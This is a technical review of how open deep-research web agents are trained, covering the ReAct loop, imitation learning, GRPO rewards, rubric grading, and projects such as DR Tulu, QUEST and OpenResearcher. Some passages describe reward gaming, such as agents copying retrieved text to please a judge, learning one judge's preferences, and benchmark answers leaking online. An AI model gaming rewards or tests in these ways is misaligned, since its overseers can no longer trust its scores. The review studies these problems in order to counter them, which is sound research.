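# Open pipelines for training AI agents to do multi-step web research: design choices, reproducibility and reliability

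## What a deep research agent does and how it is trained

A deep research agent is a language model that responds to a user's question with an answer or a report after many rounds of searching, reading and reasoning. OpenAI, Google, Perplexity and xAI each offer one as a product. *Deep Research Agents* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, contrasts these systems with retrieval-augmented generation, an older technique in which a program typically fetches documents through a fixed pipeline and the model answers from them. A deep research agent reads its first results and then chooses what to look for next.

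The companies do not publish enough for outsiders to train the same agent. Open projects publish some or all of what that takes: the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), the training questions, the recorded runs, the code, and sometimes the search engine. These projects largely agree on how the agent should work but disagree about where it should practise, which affects how well it works on the real internet and whether others can repeat the result.

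### The loop

Most of these agents follow a pattern known as ReAct, in which the model writes down a thought, makes a tool call such as a search query, reads what comes back, and starts again. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenResearcher*, give a compact notation for it. A run begins with a question $q$, a system prompt $s_0$ (the standing instructions) and a description of the available tools. At each step $t$ the model produces some reasoning $r_t$ and an action $a_t$:

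$$r_t, a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid \mathcal{H}_{t-1})$$

Here $\mathcal{H}_{t-1}$ is the history, meaning everything in the run so far, and $\pi$ is the policy, which is the language model regarded as a rule that assigns a probability to every possible next thought and action. The symbol $\sim$ means that the model samples from those probabilities, so the same question can lead to quite different runs. The environment $\mathcal{E}$ then carries out the action and returns an observation, $o_t = \mathcal{E}(a_t)$, which joins the history:

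$$\mathcal{H}_t = \mathcal{H}_{t-1} \cup \{(r_t, a_t, o_t)\}$$

The loop ends when the model stops calling tools and writes its final answer, $a_T$. The complete history $\mathcal{H}_T$ is the trajectory.

In this notation, $\mathcal{E}$ can be the live web, reached through a commercial search service and a page reader, or a local search environment. A local environment consists of a corpus (a stored collection of documents) and a retriever (a program that takes a query and returns ranked documents), both on the researchers' own machines. The tools vary too. Li and colleagues provide three: search, which returns titles, addresses and short excerpts; open, which fetches the text of a page; and find, which locates an exact string within the open page. *LiteResearcher* (Qu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses only two, and its browse tool returns a summary of the page tailored to the agent's query.

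### One short run

Li and colleagues present a run in which their trained model answers a question about which writer Merriam-Webster quoted in its Word of the Day for June 27, 2022. The reference answer is Annie Levin.

In turn 1 the model restates the task and searches for the dictionary's name, the feature and the date. The top result is the page for "jingoism". In turn 2 the model opens that page, which has 22 lines. In turn 3 its entire reasoning is the word "Scrolling", and it opens the page again, requesting 200 lines but getting the same 22. In turn 4 its reasoning picks out a quotation from Annie Levin and notes that the attribution needs checking. In turn 5 it considers whether the date is wrong, decides it isn't, and opens the page once more. It then answers "Annie Levin", with a one-sentence explanation and a stated confidence of 99%.

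Li and colleagues present this run as an example of efficiency, with five tool calls and "no wasted effort", but the printed record shows one search, three openings of the same short page, and no call in turn 4, where the find call they mention presumably belongs. The answer is still correct, and a training method based only on the final answer cannot distinguish the useful opening of the page from the redundant ones. The run is also unusually short. The model that produced the project's training data averaged 52.8 tool calls per attempt.

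### What a pipeline needs

Any pipeline starts from questions whose answers the researchers already know. Li and colleagues drew about 6,000 from an existing dataset of hard multi-step questions, while Qu and colleagues had a language model write theirs from Wikipedia and BBC News articles. Some research questions have no short answer. "What is the state of the art in immunotherapy for cervical cancer?" calls for a report, so for questions like this a project supplies a rubric, a list of points a good report should cover, and a judge model grades the report against it. (A judge model is a language model that decides whether an answer matches the reference or the rubric.)

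The agent then needs a search environment, which can differ between training and use. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) gives its agent the same three tools throughout, but searches run over stored copies of Wikipedia and scientific papers during training and go to Google during testing. *Effective Reinforcement Learning for Agentic Search by Recycling Zero-Variance Queries During Training* (2026) similarly switches from a fixed snapshot of the web to live search. Training on a stored collection is feasible because the agent issues its queries in the same form either way.

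The pipeline also needs a model to attempt the questions. This can be the model being trained or a teacher, which is a stronger model whose trajectories the smaller model (the student) learns to imitate. The remaining parts are a training method, which uses the attempts to update the weights, and a test on questions the model has not practised on.

### Learning by imitation

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate example trajectories. In the notation above, training adjusts the weights $\theta$ to make this quantity small:

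$$L(\theta) = -\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(r_t, a_t \mid \mathcal{H}_{t-1})$$

The sum is small when the student, shown the history up to step $t$, would probably have written what the teacher wrote next. *OffSeeker* (2026) applies an objective of this kind to 33,000 trajectories that proprietary models produced on the live internet. The observations $o_t$ appear in the formula only as part of the history, because the search engine supplies the search results and the agent doesn't need to learn to write them. *ActICL* (2026) explicitly makes the same choice for an agent that handles images as well as text, excluding tool outputs from the loss although the model reads them.

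The attempts are usually filtered by rejection sampling, which means generating many attempts and keeping only those whose final answer matches the reference. Li and colleagues had their teacher, OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B, attempt each question 16 times. This produced over 97,000 usable trajectories, and they trained on the roughly 55,000 that ended in a correct answer. The attempts can also come from the model being trained. *ActICL* trains each model on about 4,000 successful examples from its own runs. This needs no teacher, but it can only strengthen what the model already manages some of the time.

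Repeated attempts also yield a measure called pass@k, the share of questions answered correctly in at least one of $k$ attempts. For the teacher in *OpenResearcher*, pass@1 was 56.7% and pass@16 was 79.2%. The gap comes entirely from questions that the teacher solved on some attempts and failed on others. Pass@1 is the relevant figure for a user who receives one answer and cannot check it, while a researcher who has the reference answers can use pass@16 to find how many questions will supply at least one successful run to train on.

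### Learning by reward

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a model on its own attempts, rewarding each one according to the quality of its answer. *SAGE* (2026) notes that SFT requires full example trajectories, which are expensive to collect, while RL can use good question-answer pairs instead. *DR Tulu 2* (Chen, Faria and colleagues) lists the requirements for RL as questions, verifiers (the programs or judge models that score an answer) and a search environment. The search environment is the most demanding of these because the model must run new searches throughout training, whereas an SFT dataset needs its searches only once.

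The standard algorithm in this area is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematics problems. Earlier methods trained a second model, often as large as the first, to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO dispenses with it and compares attempts at the same question with one another. The model makes $G$ attempts, which earn rewards $R_1, \dots, R_G$, and each attempt receives an advantage:

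$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean of the $G$ rewards and $\sigma$ is their standard deviation, a measure of how widely they spread. Suppose the model attempts a question eight times and gets it right twice, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean is 0.25. The standard deviation is about 0.433 if we divide by $G$, as *Reinforce to Learn, Elect to Reason* (2026) does. Each correct attempt has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong one has −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. Other results for the same eight attempts work out as follows.

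| Correct attempts out of 8 | Advantage of each correct attempt | Advantage of each wrong attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none |

Rare successes on hard questions and rare failures on easy ones get a large weight in training. When all eight attempts score the same, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the question. (The standard deviation is then also zero, so implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator.) Qu and colleagues therefore test their questions before each stage of training and keep only those that the current model answers correctly in one to seven of eight attempts.

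Training then raises the probability of trajectories with a positive advantage and lowers the rest. *SmartSnap* (2025) writes the objective for whole agent trajectories:

$$\mathcal{J} = \frac{1}{G} \sum_{i=1}^{G} \min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_i, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\, A_i\big)$$

The ratio $\rho_i$ is the probability of trajectory $i$ under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that produced it. Clipping removes any further gain once a good trajectory has become more than $1+\epsilon$ times as likely as it was, which keeps a single batch of attempts from changing the model too much.

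In the basic form of GRPO, every token (word or piece of a word) that the model wrote in an attempt receives the same advantage. Had the Merriam-Webster run been a training attempt, the redundant "Scrolling" step would have received the same credit as the search that found the page. Over many thousands of attempts, the credit for wasteful steps should roughly cancel if they appear about as often in failed runs as in successful ones. This is harder to achieve when a trajectory has 50 or 100 calls and only one reward at the end.

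Projects combine the two methods in different ways. Asai's lecture slides, *Deep Research Agents*, describe the common recipe as SFT to teach basic tool use, followed by RL with checkable rewards. *LiteResearcher* follows this recipe. *OpenResearcher* stops after SFT, while *DR Tulu 2* skips the teacher's trajectories and uses only RL.

### The tests

BrowseComp, one of four tests that recur in this literature, consists of 1,266 questions with short answers that are hard to find and easy to check. According to Asai, its writers kept only questions that the model GPT-4o could not solve, that five Google searches could not answer, and that another person could not solve within ten minutes. One question asks for a fictional character who sometimes addresses the audience, has a backstory involving ascetics, and had a television show of fewer than 50 episodes (Plastic Man). Agents take this test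 on the live web, where some of the answers have leaked, according to Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026).

*BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) is a version of BrowseComp with a fixed corpus. It combines 830 of the original questions with a collection of 100,195 web documents, which includes pages that support each answer and plausible distractors. *CORE* (November 2026) still evaluates agents on all 830 questions. Li and colleagues use "gold document" in the usual sense, for documents that together hold the evidence needed to derive the correct answer, while the BrowseComp-Plus annotators used it only for documents that contain the answer itself.

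GAIA contains tasks for general-purpose assistants that are conceptually simple for people but take a machine several steps of browsing and reasoning. Web research projects generally use its 103 text-only questions. xbench-DeepSearch has 100 questions that require sustained searching on the open web. With so few questions, two equally good agents can score a few points apart by chance.

### What "reproducible" can mean

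The open projects nearly all present reproducibility as a goal, and the word covers three rather different achievements.

The most modest form of reproduction is to rerun the released files and get the published score, but even this requires knowing exactly which files were used. According to the model card for rl-research's *DR Tulu-8B*, an open agent from 2025, the first release was at training step 1,000, the second at step 1,900 and the final one at step 4,000, and some checkpoints in between no longer exist. If a paper reports a score for "DR Tulu-8B" without giving the step, readers can't tell which version was tested. On a live-web test, even identical weights can score differently a month later because the search results have changed.

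A stronger result is to rebuild the agent by following the published procedure to produce new data or a new model. *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?* (2026) does something close to this with Search-R1, an early search agent trained by RL over Wikipedia. It copies Search-R1's generation pipeline, dataset and retriever, then varies the prompt, the reward and the optimisation method. A rebuilt agent will rarely be identical to the original. The teacher model in *OpenResearcher* samples its words at random, so a second team using the same corpus should expect different trajectories but similar accuracy if the procedure is sound.

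Reaching the same conclusion with a different setup is harder still, but a general claim about training requires it. A finding that a certain reward works best is much more useful if it also holds with another group's questions, retriever and starting model. Two projects can release everything and have their results reproduced exactly, yet still contradict each other. *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols* (2026) describes a field that is short of such evidence, where projects choose their retrieval source and tools without a common standard and researchers disagree on what drives the improvements they report.

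### Where the projects part

Open projects have taken three approaches to training these agents. Some, including Alibaba's Tongyi DeepResearch and the original DR Tulu, train on the live web. *OpenResearcher* records a teacher model's runs over a fixed document collection and trains a student model to imitate them. *LiteResearcher* and *DR Tulu 2* train the model with reinforcement learning in a simulated search environment, stocked in advance with real web pages.

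The projects disagree on four questions. The first is whether skills learned in simulation carry over to the live web. *DR Tulu 2* reports no loss, but acknowledges earlier work that found one. The second is which design choices account for an agent's gains, which is hard to tell because projects tend to change the questions, corpus, tools and training method all at once. The third is whether to test agents on the live web, where people will use them, or on a fixed collection that every group can share. The fourth is how much a project must release, and hold constant, before others can repeat its result.

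## The case for training on the live web

The simplest argument for training a deep research agent on the live web is that people will use it there, and practice should resemble use. A commercial search service ranks pages by rules that the agent can't inspect and that change without notice. Useful text often sits among menus, advertisements and links to other stories. Some links are dead, and some facts are only a few days old. An agent that has practised only on a tidy collection of pages has never had to give up on one that won't load, or rephrase a query because the first ten results were online shops. On this view, handling such conditions is a large part of web research, and a simulation will always miss some of them because nobody can list them all in advance.

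Xie, Lin and colleagues (2026) write in *QUEST* that web research requires picking out the relevant text from a long, noisy page, a skill "largely absent in models trained on clean document corpora". However, they teach this skill with about a million examples made from stored copies of raw web pages, so noisy pages alone are not a reason to train live. Shifting search results, new pages and failed requests are a better reason, because they are harder to store.

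Fresh pages also matter for grading answers. *DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2026) trained its agent mostly on questions from real users. Its instructions for selecting questions give a high rating to one that asks for the best current result on a coding benchmark. A judge model relying on its memory can't tell whether the answer to such a question is up to date, so grading needs a search too.

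### From query to reward

In a live pipeline, the model's reward depends on services run by several outside companies. QUEST, which researchers at Ohio State University and Amazon released in May 2026, relies on particularly many of these services.

When the model writes a search query, the program first looks for the same query in a cache of earlier queries and their results. If that fails, it looks for a cached query with nearly the same meaning and returns that query's results. It pays Serper, a service that returns Google results, only when both lookups fail, and then adds the new results to the cache.

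The agent next chooses an address and specifies what information to look for on the page. The program checks a second cache for that exact address and, if it isn't there, fetches the page through Jina, a page-reading service. GPT-5-mini reads the page for the specified information and writes the extract that the agent sees. If GPT-5-mini has reached its limit on requests per minute, DeepSeek V3.2 is used instead. The agent can continue like this for up to 100 rounds before it answers, and an evaluation program then scores the answer.

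DR Tulu has a simpler chain, with a limit of ten tool calls per attempt. During training it reads pages with Crawl4AI, a free program, and truncates long ones, while during testing it uses Jina and has Qwen3-8B summarise long pages. Shao and colleagues found that changing the page reader had little effect on the results. This counts against the strictest version of the argument for live training, since the agent evidently didn't need to practise with the reader it would use later.

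Caching also makes "live" a matter of degree. QUEST uses the same caches for writing tasks, recording example runs and RL, so during RL the agent can receive a page that the project fetched while writing the tasks. This saves money but loses some of the freshness that justifies live training. In one experiment, *MTA-Agent* (2026), a recipe for agents that handle images as well as text, makes no outside calls during RL. The program compares each tool call with stored ones, returns the result of the closest match if the similarity exceeds 0.75, and otherwise returns an error.

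### DR Tulu and its evolving rubrics

DR Tulu-8B, first released in November 2025, writes long reports with citations and is built on Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. Shao and colleagues first had GPT-5 research and answer questions with the same three tools that DR Tulu would have: Google search, a page reader and a search engine for scientific papers. GPT-5's real reasoning is hidden, so they told it to write mock reasoning before each tool call, according to the Allen Institute for AI's announcement, *DR Tulu* (2025). They used SFT on about 16,000 of these trajectories to teach the model basic habits, then RL on about 9,000 further questions, all requiring long answers.

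The reward comes from a rubric. For a question $x$ and a report $y$, the score is

$$S(x,y) = \frac{\sum_k w_k\, J(r_k, y)}{\sum_{k:\,w_k>0} w_k}$$

Here $r_k$ is an item in the rubric, $w_k$ is its weight, and $J$ is the judge model's mark, which can be 0, 0.5 or 1. An item that describes a fault can have a negative weight. Suppose a rubric has two desirable items, each with weight 1, and one fault with weight −1. A report that fully satisfies one desirable item and half satisfies the other scores 1.5 / 2 = 0.75. If it also has the fault, its score falls to 0.25.

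With a fixed rubric, the model has thousands of training steps in which to learn what the judge scores highly. It may, for example, copy retrieved text word for word so that every citation matches its source. Shao and colleagues therefore revise the rubrics during training. Before training, they run a web or paper search on each question and have GPT-4.1-mini write an initial rubric from the results. This initial rubric remains in use throughout training. At each step, the agent makes eight attempts at each of 32 questions. GPT-4.1 compares the eight attempts at a question, including what each one found, and writes new rubric items. Some reward useful evidence that an attempt found and the existing rubric omits. Others penalise tricks such as copying.

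The program scores all eight attempts on the new items and discards any item on which they all receive the same mark. Such an item wouldn't affect training, because it moves all eight scores equally and GRPO uses only the differences between them. Of the rest, the program keeps the five items whose marks vary most.

The scores rose substantially during training. All four tests in the table require long answers. They cover scientific literature (ScholarQA-CS2), health (HealthBench), scholarly questions from many fields (ResearchQA) and general research (DeepResearch Bench).

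| Test | Qwen3-8B with search | After SFT | After 1,000 RL steps | After 4,000 RL steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScholarQA-CS2 | 57.2 | 72.3 | 85.8 | 88.3 |
| HealthBench | 5.9 | 38.1 | 42.2 | 52.8 |
| ResearchQA | 46.3 | 68.5 | 70.2 | 75.7 |
| DeepResearch Bench | 18.2 | 39.0 | 40.1 | 45.4 |
| Average | 31.9 | 53.9 | 59.6 | 65.6 |

RL added 11.7 points to the average, and about half of that came after step 1,000. The average score on short factual questions also rose, from 58.0 to 61.3, although the RL stage contained no such questions.

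The evolving items account for a modest share of the gain. When Shao and colleagues trained with only the initial rubrics for 2,500 steps, the average was up to two points lower, although the gap was still widening. They also compared kinds of fixed rubric over 500 steps, starting from an earlier SFT model that averaged 54.7. Using one general rubric for all questions gave an average of 54.8. Rubrics that a model wrote from memory raised it to 55.6, and rubrics based on a search raised it to 56.7. Searching before writing the rubric seems to help, but nearly all of the improvement was on ScholarQA-CS2, and these runs used only scientific questions.

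A stronger judge model is not essential either. When Qwen3-8B, the model DR Tulu started from, both wrote and applied the rubrics, the average score after 1,000 steps was 58.3, compared with 59.6 when GPT models did so.

Shao and colleagues report that DR Tulu beats Tongyi DeepResearch, the best earlier open agent in their comparison, by 15.6 points on average. Much of that lead comes from ScholarQA-CS2, which gives marks for citations, and Tongyi DeepResearch doesn't write any. On the other three tests, the lead averages 6.8 points. DR Tulu does badly outside report writing. When Xie and colleagues ran it on Mind2Web 2, which requires answers to meet a list of specific conditions and cite their sources, it succeeded on 1.6% of tasks.

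Ai2 released the model weights, the training questions, the training and evaluation code, and the library that manages the tool calls.

### QUEST and its tree-shaped tasks

Xie and colleagues wanted one agent that could find obscure facts, support its claims with citations and write reports. The agent searches the live web, and its tasks also come from there. To create a task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 browses for information about keywords trending on Google and collects conditions that a good answer should satisfy. It arranges these in a rubric tree, in which each leaf is a check that the answer passes or fails, and each branch combines the results below it. Claude then writes a question to fit the tree, and GPT-5 writes a Python program to apply the rubric.

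Because the rubric comes before the question, a task can have more than one right answer. For example, the instructions forbid a rubric that accepts only Madison Square Garden as New York's major concert arena. The rubric must test whether the venue the agent names meets the stated conditions. An agent that meets some of the conditions gets partial credit, whereas it would get none on a question with one short answer.

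Report tasks follow a similar process, with four fixed branches: instruction following, comprehensiveness, readability and insight. Filtering reduced 17,000 fact-based tasks to 5,934 and 3,000 report tasks to 2,227, for a total of 8,161.

Long runs create a separate problem because search results and pages fill the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. When the text in QUEST's window passes 16,000 tokens, GPT-5-mini condenses the history into a structured note, from which the agent continues. The note lists past queries and visited pages, and sorts claims into trusted, untrusted and uncertain. For each uncertain claim, it includes a next action, such as a web address to visit. Xie and colleagues treated the stretch between two condensations as a separate training example, which let them train on runs of more than 200,000 tokens with only 16 GPUs. The agent trained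 on runs of up to 100 rounds but can continue past 200 in use.

Training has three stages:

1. Mid-training comes before the usual SFT and uses about 1.36 million short exercises, in which the model condenses a history or extracts the relevant part of a raw page. All of these exercises are by-products of other parts of the project.
2. For SFT, Tongyi DeepResearch acts as the teacher and attempts each task five times. When it fails a fact-based task, it gets up to three more attempts with the evaluation results as a hint. This yielded about 24,000 trajectories.
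3. RL uses 1,133 tasks, including the 864 fact-based ones that the teacher never solved.

The reward in the RL stage combines the rubric score $s_{\text{rubric}}$ with $s_{\text{fact}}$, the share of the report's citations that support their claims:

$$R = 0.75\, s_{\text{rubric}} + 0.25\, s_{\text{fact}}\, s_{\text{rubric}}$$

An answer that satisfies the whole rubric but has sound citations for only 60% of its claims scores 0.75 + 0.15 = 0.90. An answer that fails the rubric entirely scores 0, however good its citations are. If the checker can't determine whether a page supports a claim, the citation is left out of the calculation.

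The main models have 30 and 35 billion parameters. The 30B version starts from an open model of the same size as Tongyi DeepResearch, so comparing it with Tongyi DeepResearch is the most informative about the recipe. The 35B version starts from a newer model. Mind2Web 2 tests citations, and the last two tests in the table require reports.

| Agent | BrowseComp | GAIA | Mind2Web 2 | DeepResearch Bench | LiveResearchBench |
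|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 43.4 | 70.9 | 16.7 | 40.5 | 56.3 |
| QUEST-30B | 37.0 | 69.0 | 28.6 | 45.3 | 74.1 |
| QUEST-35B | 45.5 | 80.8 | 30.7 | 48.2 | 68.2 |

QUEST-30B is worse than its teacher at finding facts but much better at citations and reports, as one would expect from its mixture of tasks. Four annotators also ranked unlabelled reports on 100 tasks from best (1) to worst (4). QUEST's average rank was 2.29, well ahead of Tongyi DeepResearch at 3.79 but behind OpenAI's and Google's current products, at 1.83 and 2.09 respectively.

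Xie and colleagues also report a much higher BrowseComp score for QUEST-35B, 64.6, which they use when comparing it with commercial agents. They got this score by having the agent discard its entire context whenever the window filled up. This change in how the agent handles its memory during the test raised the score by 19 points with the same weights, so it is difficult to attribute a BrowseComp score to training on the live web, or to any other single part of a recipe.

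Xie and colleagues also trained models with 2, 4 and 9 billion parameters, using SFT alone. Performance generally improved with size. They describe even the 2B model as competitive with OpenAI's agents on some fact-finding tests, including GAIA, but it was far behind on reports. They suggest that models this small could run locally where privacy matters, as in medical research. In the default configuration, however, GPT-5-mini still reads the web pages and condenses the history, so some of the agent's ability comes from a much stronger model, and the user's research passes through OpenAI's servers. To keep its research private, a hospital would need to replace GPT-5-mini in both roles and test the agent again.

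An agent can adapt too closely to the tools it trains with. SFT improved QUEST's results on every fact-based test in the comparison except BrowseComp-Plus, which allows only a search tool. There, the model kept trying to call tools from its training that the test did not provide.

### Tongyi DeepResearch and MiroThinker

Alibaba's Tongyi DeepResearch is less open than either of these projects. Shao and colleagues list its weights and evaluation code as public, but its training code and data as withheld. According to Xie and colleagues, its synthetic training questions each have a single answer, which fits its strong results on BrowseComp and its weaker reports. Outsiders can't rebuild it from what Alibaba released, but they can use its weights, which nearly all of QUEST's example trajectories depend on. MiroThinker, a family of research agents from the company MiroMind, also has public weights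 and works with live search tools.

### What live training costs

The search fees for a live run are noticeable but not enormous. DR Tulu trained for 4,000 steps, with 32 questions per step and eight attempts at each, for a total of 1,024,000 attempts. Ai2 prices the maximum of ten searches per attempt at about $0.0075, so searches for the whole run would cost at most about $7,700. At six or seven paid searches per attempt, they would cost about $5,000. Smaller runs cost less, and *SearchGym* (2026) reports over $500 for ASearcher, an earlier agent trained on the live web. These sums cover one run each. *OffSeeker* makes similar estimates for several projects and warns that the real costs are probably much higher, because the estimates leave out exploratory experiments.

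Rate limits were a bigger problem for DR Tulu than search fees. The final run took 70 days on 16 GPUs, or about 25 minutes per step, and Shao and colleagues found that adding computing power didn't speed it up, because the search services limited how many requests they accepted at a time. *DEEPRUBRIC* estimates the total cost of training DR Tulu at over $30,000, compared with about $1,700 for its own method. Search fees can explain only a minor part of that total, but the GPUs presumably spent some of their time waiting for search results. To reduce the waiting, DR Tulu's software sends each tool call as soon as the model writes it and works on other attempts until the result arrives. It also caches repeated queries.

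The services can also fail in the middle of a run. Soon after step 1,000, Shao and colleagues accidentally ran out of Serper credits, and training continued for some time while every Google search returned an error. Rewards fell and the agent's outputs became shorter. The model at step 1,900 was still clearly better than the one at step 1,000, and the researchers conclude that training is somewhat robust to tool errors. The outage did no lasting damage, but the evidence for robustness is fairly weak, because they had refilled the account by then and the model could have made all its progress before or after the outage. For QUEST, the main danger was a limit on requests to GPT-5-mini. QUEST's backup model handled only about 3% of the calls, but RL became unstable without a backup.

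Checking answers also adds delays. QUEST's evaluation programs take about four minutes per answer on average and sometimes 30, so they run in parallel while training continues with the answers that already have scores. DR Tulu's separate reward for good citations needed so many calls that Shao and colleagues turned it off after 650 steps. They turned it back on for the last 650 steps because the citations had got worse.

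Even when every service works, the rewards are noisy. Xie and colleagues first had a judge model mark each report by itself, and about half scored close to the maximum. They then had the judge choose between the agent's report and a teacher model's, and the agent lost almost every time. Neither method gave the model much to learn from. In the final version, the judge marks both reports, and the agent's score is its share of the combined marks. A share of at least one half earns the full reward. If the agent's report gets 0.72 and the teacher's gets 0.80, the agent's share is 0.47, which converts to a reward of 0.5.

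This version still depends on the judge. When Xie and colleagues had a second model rank the same three reports on each of 45 tasks, its order matched the first judge's on 28 of them. The Python checks for fact-based tasks are more dependable. Their results matched those of human annotators in 108 of 110 cases, and in the other two they accepted a wrong answer.

Shao and colleagues found a related problem across their training runs, where the models with the highest training rewards did not always do best on the tests. They suspect the agent was learning one judge's preferences, while the tests used other judges and rubrics.

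## Learning from research runs recorded over a fixed document collection

Rate limits and a search outage held up DR Tulu because its training depended on outside services. The OpenResearcher project removes nearly all of that dependence. Li and colleagues used the web once, to gather evidence for about 6,000 questions, and stored this evidence among millions of other pages on their own machines. A teacher model then researched the questions within this collection, and a student model learned to imitate the recorded runs without running any searches itself.

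Recording research runs over a fixed document collection saves search fees and makes the runs repeatable. It also makes failures easier to explain. When the pages containing the evidence are marked, which they aren't on the live web, researchers can check whether the agent never found the right page or found it and drew the wrong conclusion.

When Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) announced the project in February, they also compared what earlier projects had released. They reported that Search-R1 had published everything except its trajectories, MiroThinker everything except a search environment, and Tongyi DeepResearch only its weights. They have put their own model, trajectories, document collection and search index online.

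### How OpenResearcher records its runs

The questions come from MiroVerse, a dataset that MiroMind built to train MiroThinker. Li and colleagues took a random tenth of it and had a language model shorten each reference answer to a name, a number or a brief phrase. MiroVerse also includes a recorded run for every question. MiroMind describes each run as verified, but Li and colleagues found the runs unsuitable for training because the evidence did not always support the answer, many searches were short or degenerate, and tool use varied widely. They kept only the questions and answers.

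The collection then had to contain the evidence for each answer, because otherwise a failed run could mean either poor searching or a missing page. For each question, Li and colleagues combined the question and its answer into a single query, sent it to Serper, and cleaned and deduplicated the results. Including the answer makes supporting pages much easier to find, and the teacher never sees the answer. The searches produced about 10,000 documents, or fewer than two per question. These are called "gold" documents, but the steps described don't include checking that each page supports the answer. The step is still essential, because a student trained without these documents fails almost completely on BrowseComp-Plus.

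Li and colleagues mixed the evidence with 15 million pages from FineWeb, a large public collection of web text, to make it hard to find. About one page in 1,500 is a gold document. The paper gives the collection's size as roughly 10 trillion tokens, which would be over 650,000 tokens per page. The project's code repository gives about 11 billion, or around 730 per page, which is far more plausible.

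The agent searches with a dense retriever. An embedding model, Qwen3-Embedding-8B, turns each document into a vector (a long list of numbers), giving similar vectors to texts with similar meanings. The model also turns each of the agent's queries into a vector, and the FAISS library finds the documents with the closest vectors. The retriever can therefore return a page that shares no words with the query. The agent sees the top ten results and can inspect them with the open and find tools.

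The teacher, GPT-OSS-120B, has open weights and a permissive licence, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), so other groups can run it. Each of its 16 attempts at a question could last up to 150 turns and 128,000 tokens. Li and colleagues discarded attempts that ran too long, contained malformed tool calls or reached no answer, which left more than 97,000. Sixteen attempts at 6,000 questions would make only 96,000, so either they discarded very few or there were well over 6,000 questions.

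The teacher can be difficult to set up, according to NVIDIA's *Deep Research Trajectories with NeMo Data Designer and MCP Tool Use*, which describes a smaller version of the pipeline. GPT-OSS-120B searched and read pages as intended, but vLLM, the program serving it, put all the model's text under "reasoning" and left the answer blank. OpenResearcher's code avoids this problem by reading the model's raw output. NVIDIA used Claude Opus 4.5 and Nemotron-3-Nano instead. On 64 questions, Claude completed 55 runs and got 41 right, while Nemotron completed 61 and got 32 right.

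Nemotron-3-Nano is also OpenResearcher's student model. It has about 30 billion parameters and uses about 3 billion of them for each token. SFT on the roughly 55,000 correct runs took about eight hours on eight GPUs.

### What the student gained

All scores in the table are percentages of questions answered correctly. The last three tests used live search through Serper.

| Model | BrowseComp-Plus | BrowseComp | GAIA | xbench-DeepSearch |
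|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3-Nano without this training | 20.8 | 10.6 | 50.5 | 55.0 |
| OpenResearcher | 54.8 | 26.3 | 64.1 | 65.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B (teacher) | 62.2 | – | – | – |

On BrowseComp-Plus, the student closed more than four-fifths of the gap between its starting model and a teacher four times its size. It also improved on the live web, although it was never trained there. The gain on BrowseComp, which has 1,266 questions, is far too large to be chance. The gains on the other two live tests are less certain, since they amount to 14 of 103 questions on GAIA and 10 of 100 on xbench. Li and colleagues give no live-web scores for the teacher, so it isn't clear how much of the teacher's live-web ability the student acquired.

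The OpenResearcher paper also omits Tongyi DeepResearch from its live-web comparison, but includes it for BrowseComp-Plus, where OpenResearcher scores 54.8 and Tongyi DeepResearch 44.5. On the live web, Tongyi DeepResearch scores higher, by 17 points on BrowseComp and about seven on GAIA. Each agent outscored the other in the kind of environment where it had trained, but the two also differ in their starting models, training questions and training methods.

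### What local search really costs

Li and colleagues estimate that their runs made 5.76 million search requests. They put the cost at $5,760 through Serper, $28,800 through a more expensive service, and $0 with their own retriever. Both the request count and the $0 cost need correcting.

Li and colleagues report an average of 33.6 searches per run. For 97,000 runs, that makes about 3.3 million requests, which would cost about $3,300 through Serper. Even if every tool call counted as a search, the total would be only 5.1 million, not 5.76 million. Discarded attempts could explain the difference only if there were many thousands of them. More likely, someone estimated the number in advance, because 5.76 million is exactly 96,000 times 60, and they give the size of the dataset as 96,000 in the code repository.

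The local retriever has no search fees, but it needs GPUs. The table assumes the index ran for as long as the teacher did, about two days.

| Work | Hardware and time | GPU-hours | Also necessary with live search? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turning documents into vectors | 8 A100s for 8 hours | 64 | No |
| Serving the index | 4 H100s for 2 days | 192 | No |
| Running the teacher | 64 H100s for 2 days | 3,072 | Yes |
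| Training the student | 8 H100s for 8 hours | 64 | Yes |

Local search therefore took about 256 GPU-hours. At an illustrative price of $2 per GPU-hour, that is about $500, compared with $3,300 for Serper. Local search would remain cheaper until a GPU-hour cost nearly $13. The comparison leaves out page reading, and including it would favour local search further. The teacher opened about 16 pages per run, or 1.6 million in total, and a live pipeline would have to fetch them, possibly through a paid service.

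Local search therefore saves money, but only a modest part of the budget. At the same $2, running the teacher would cost over $6,000 wherever it searched. The OpenResearcher team may have paid much less, because several companies provided GPUs and search credits. The saving grows with reuse, since another team can download the index and record new runs without repeating the embedding. Local search also has no rate limits, which may matter more than the fees, given how long DR Tulu took to train. Testing the finished agent on the live web still requires a paid Serper account, and the judge model requires an OpenAI account.

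### OffSeeker: live runs, offline training

A project can train an agent on recorded runs, which avoids searching during training and doesn't require building a local search engine. *OffSeeker*, a January 2026 paper from Fudan University, Tencent and the University of Hong Kong, gathers its questions and example runs on the real web, then trains on the recordings.

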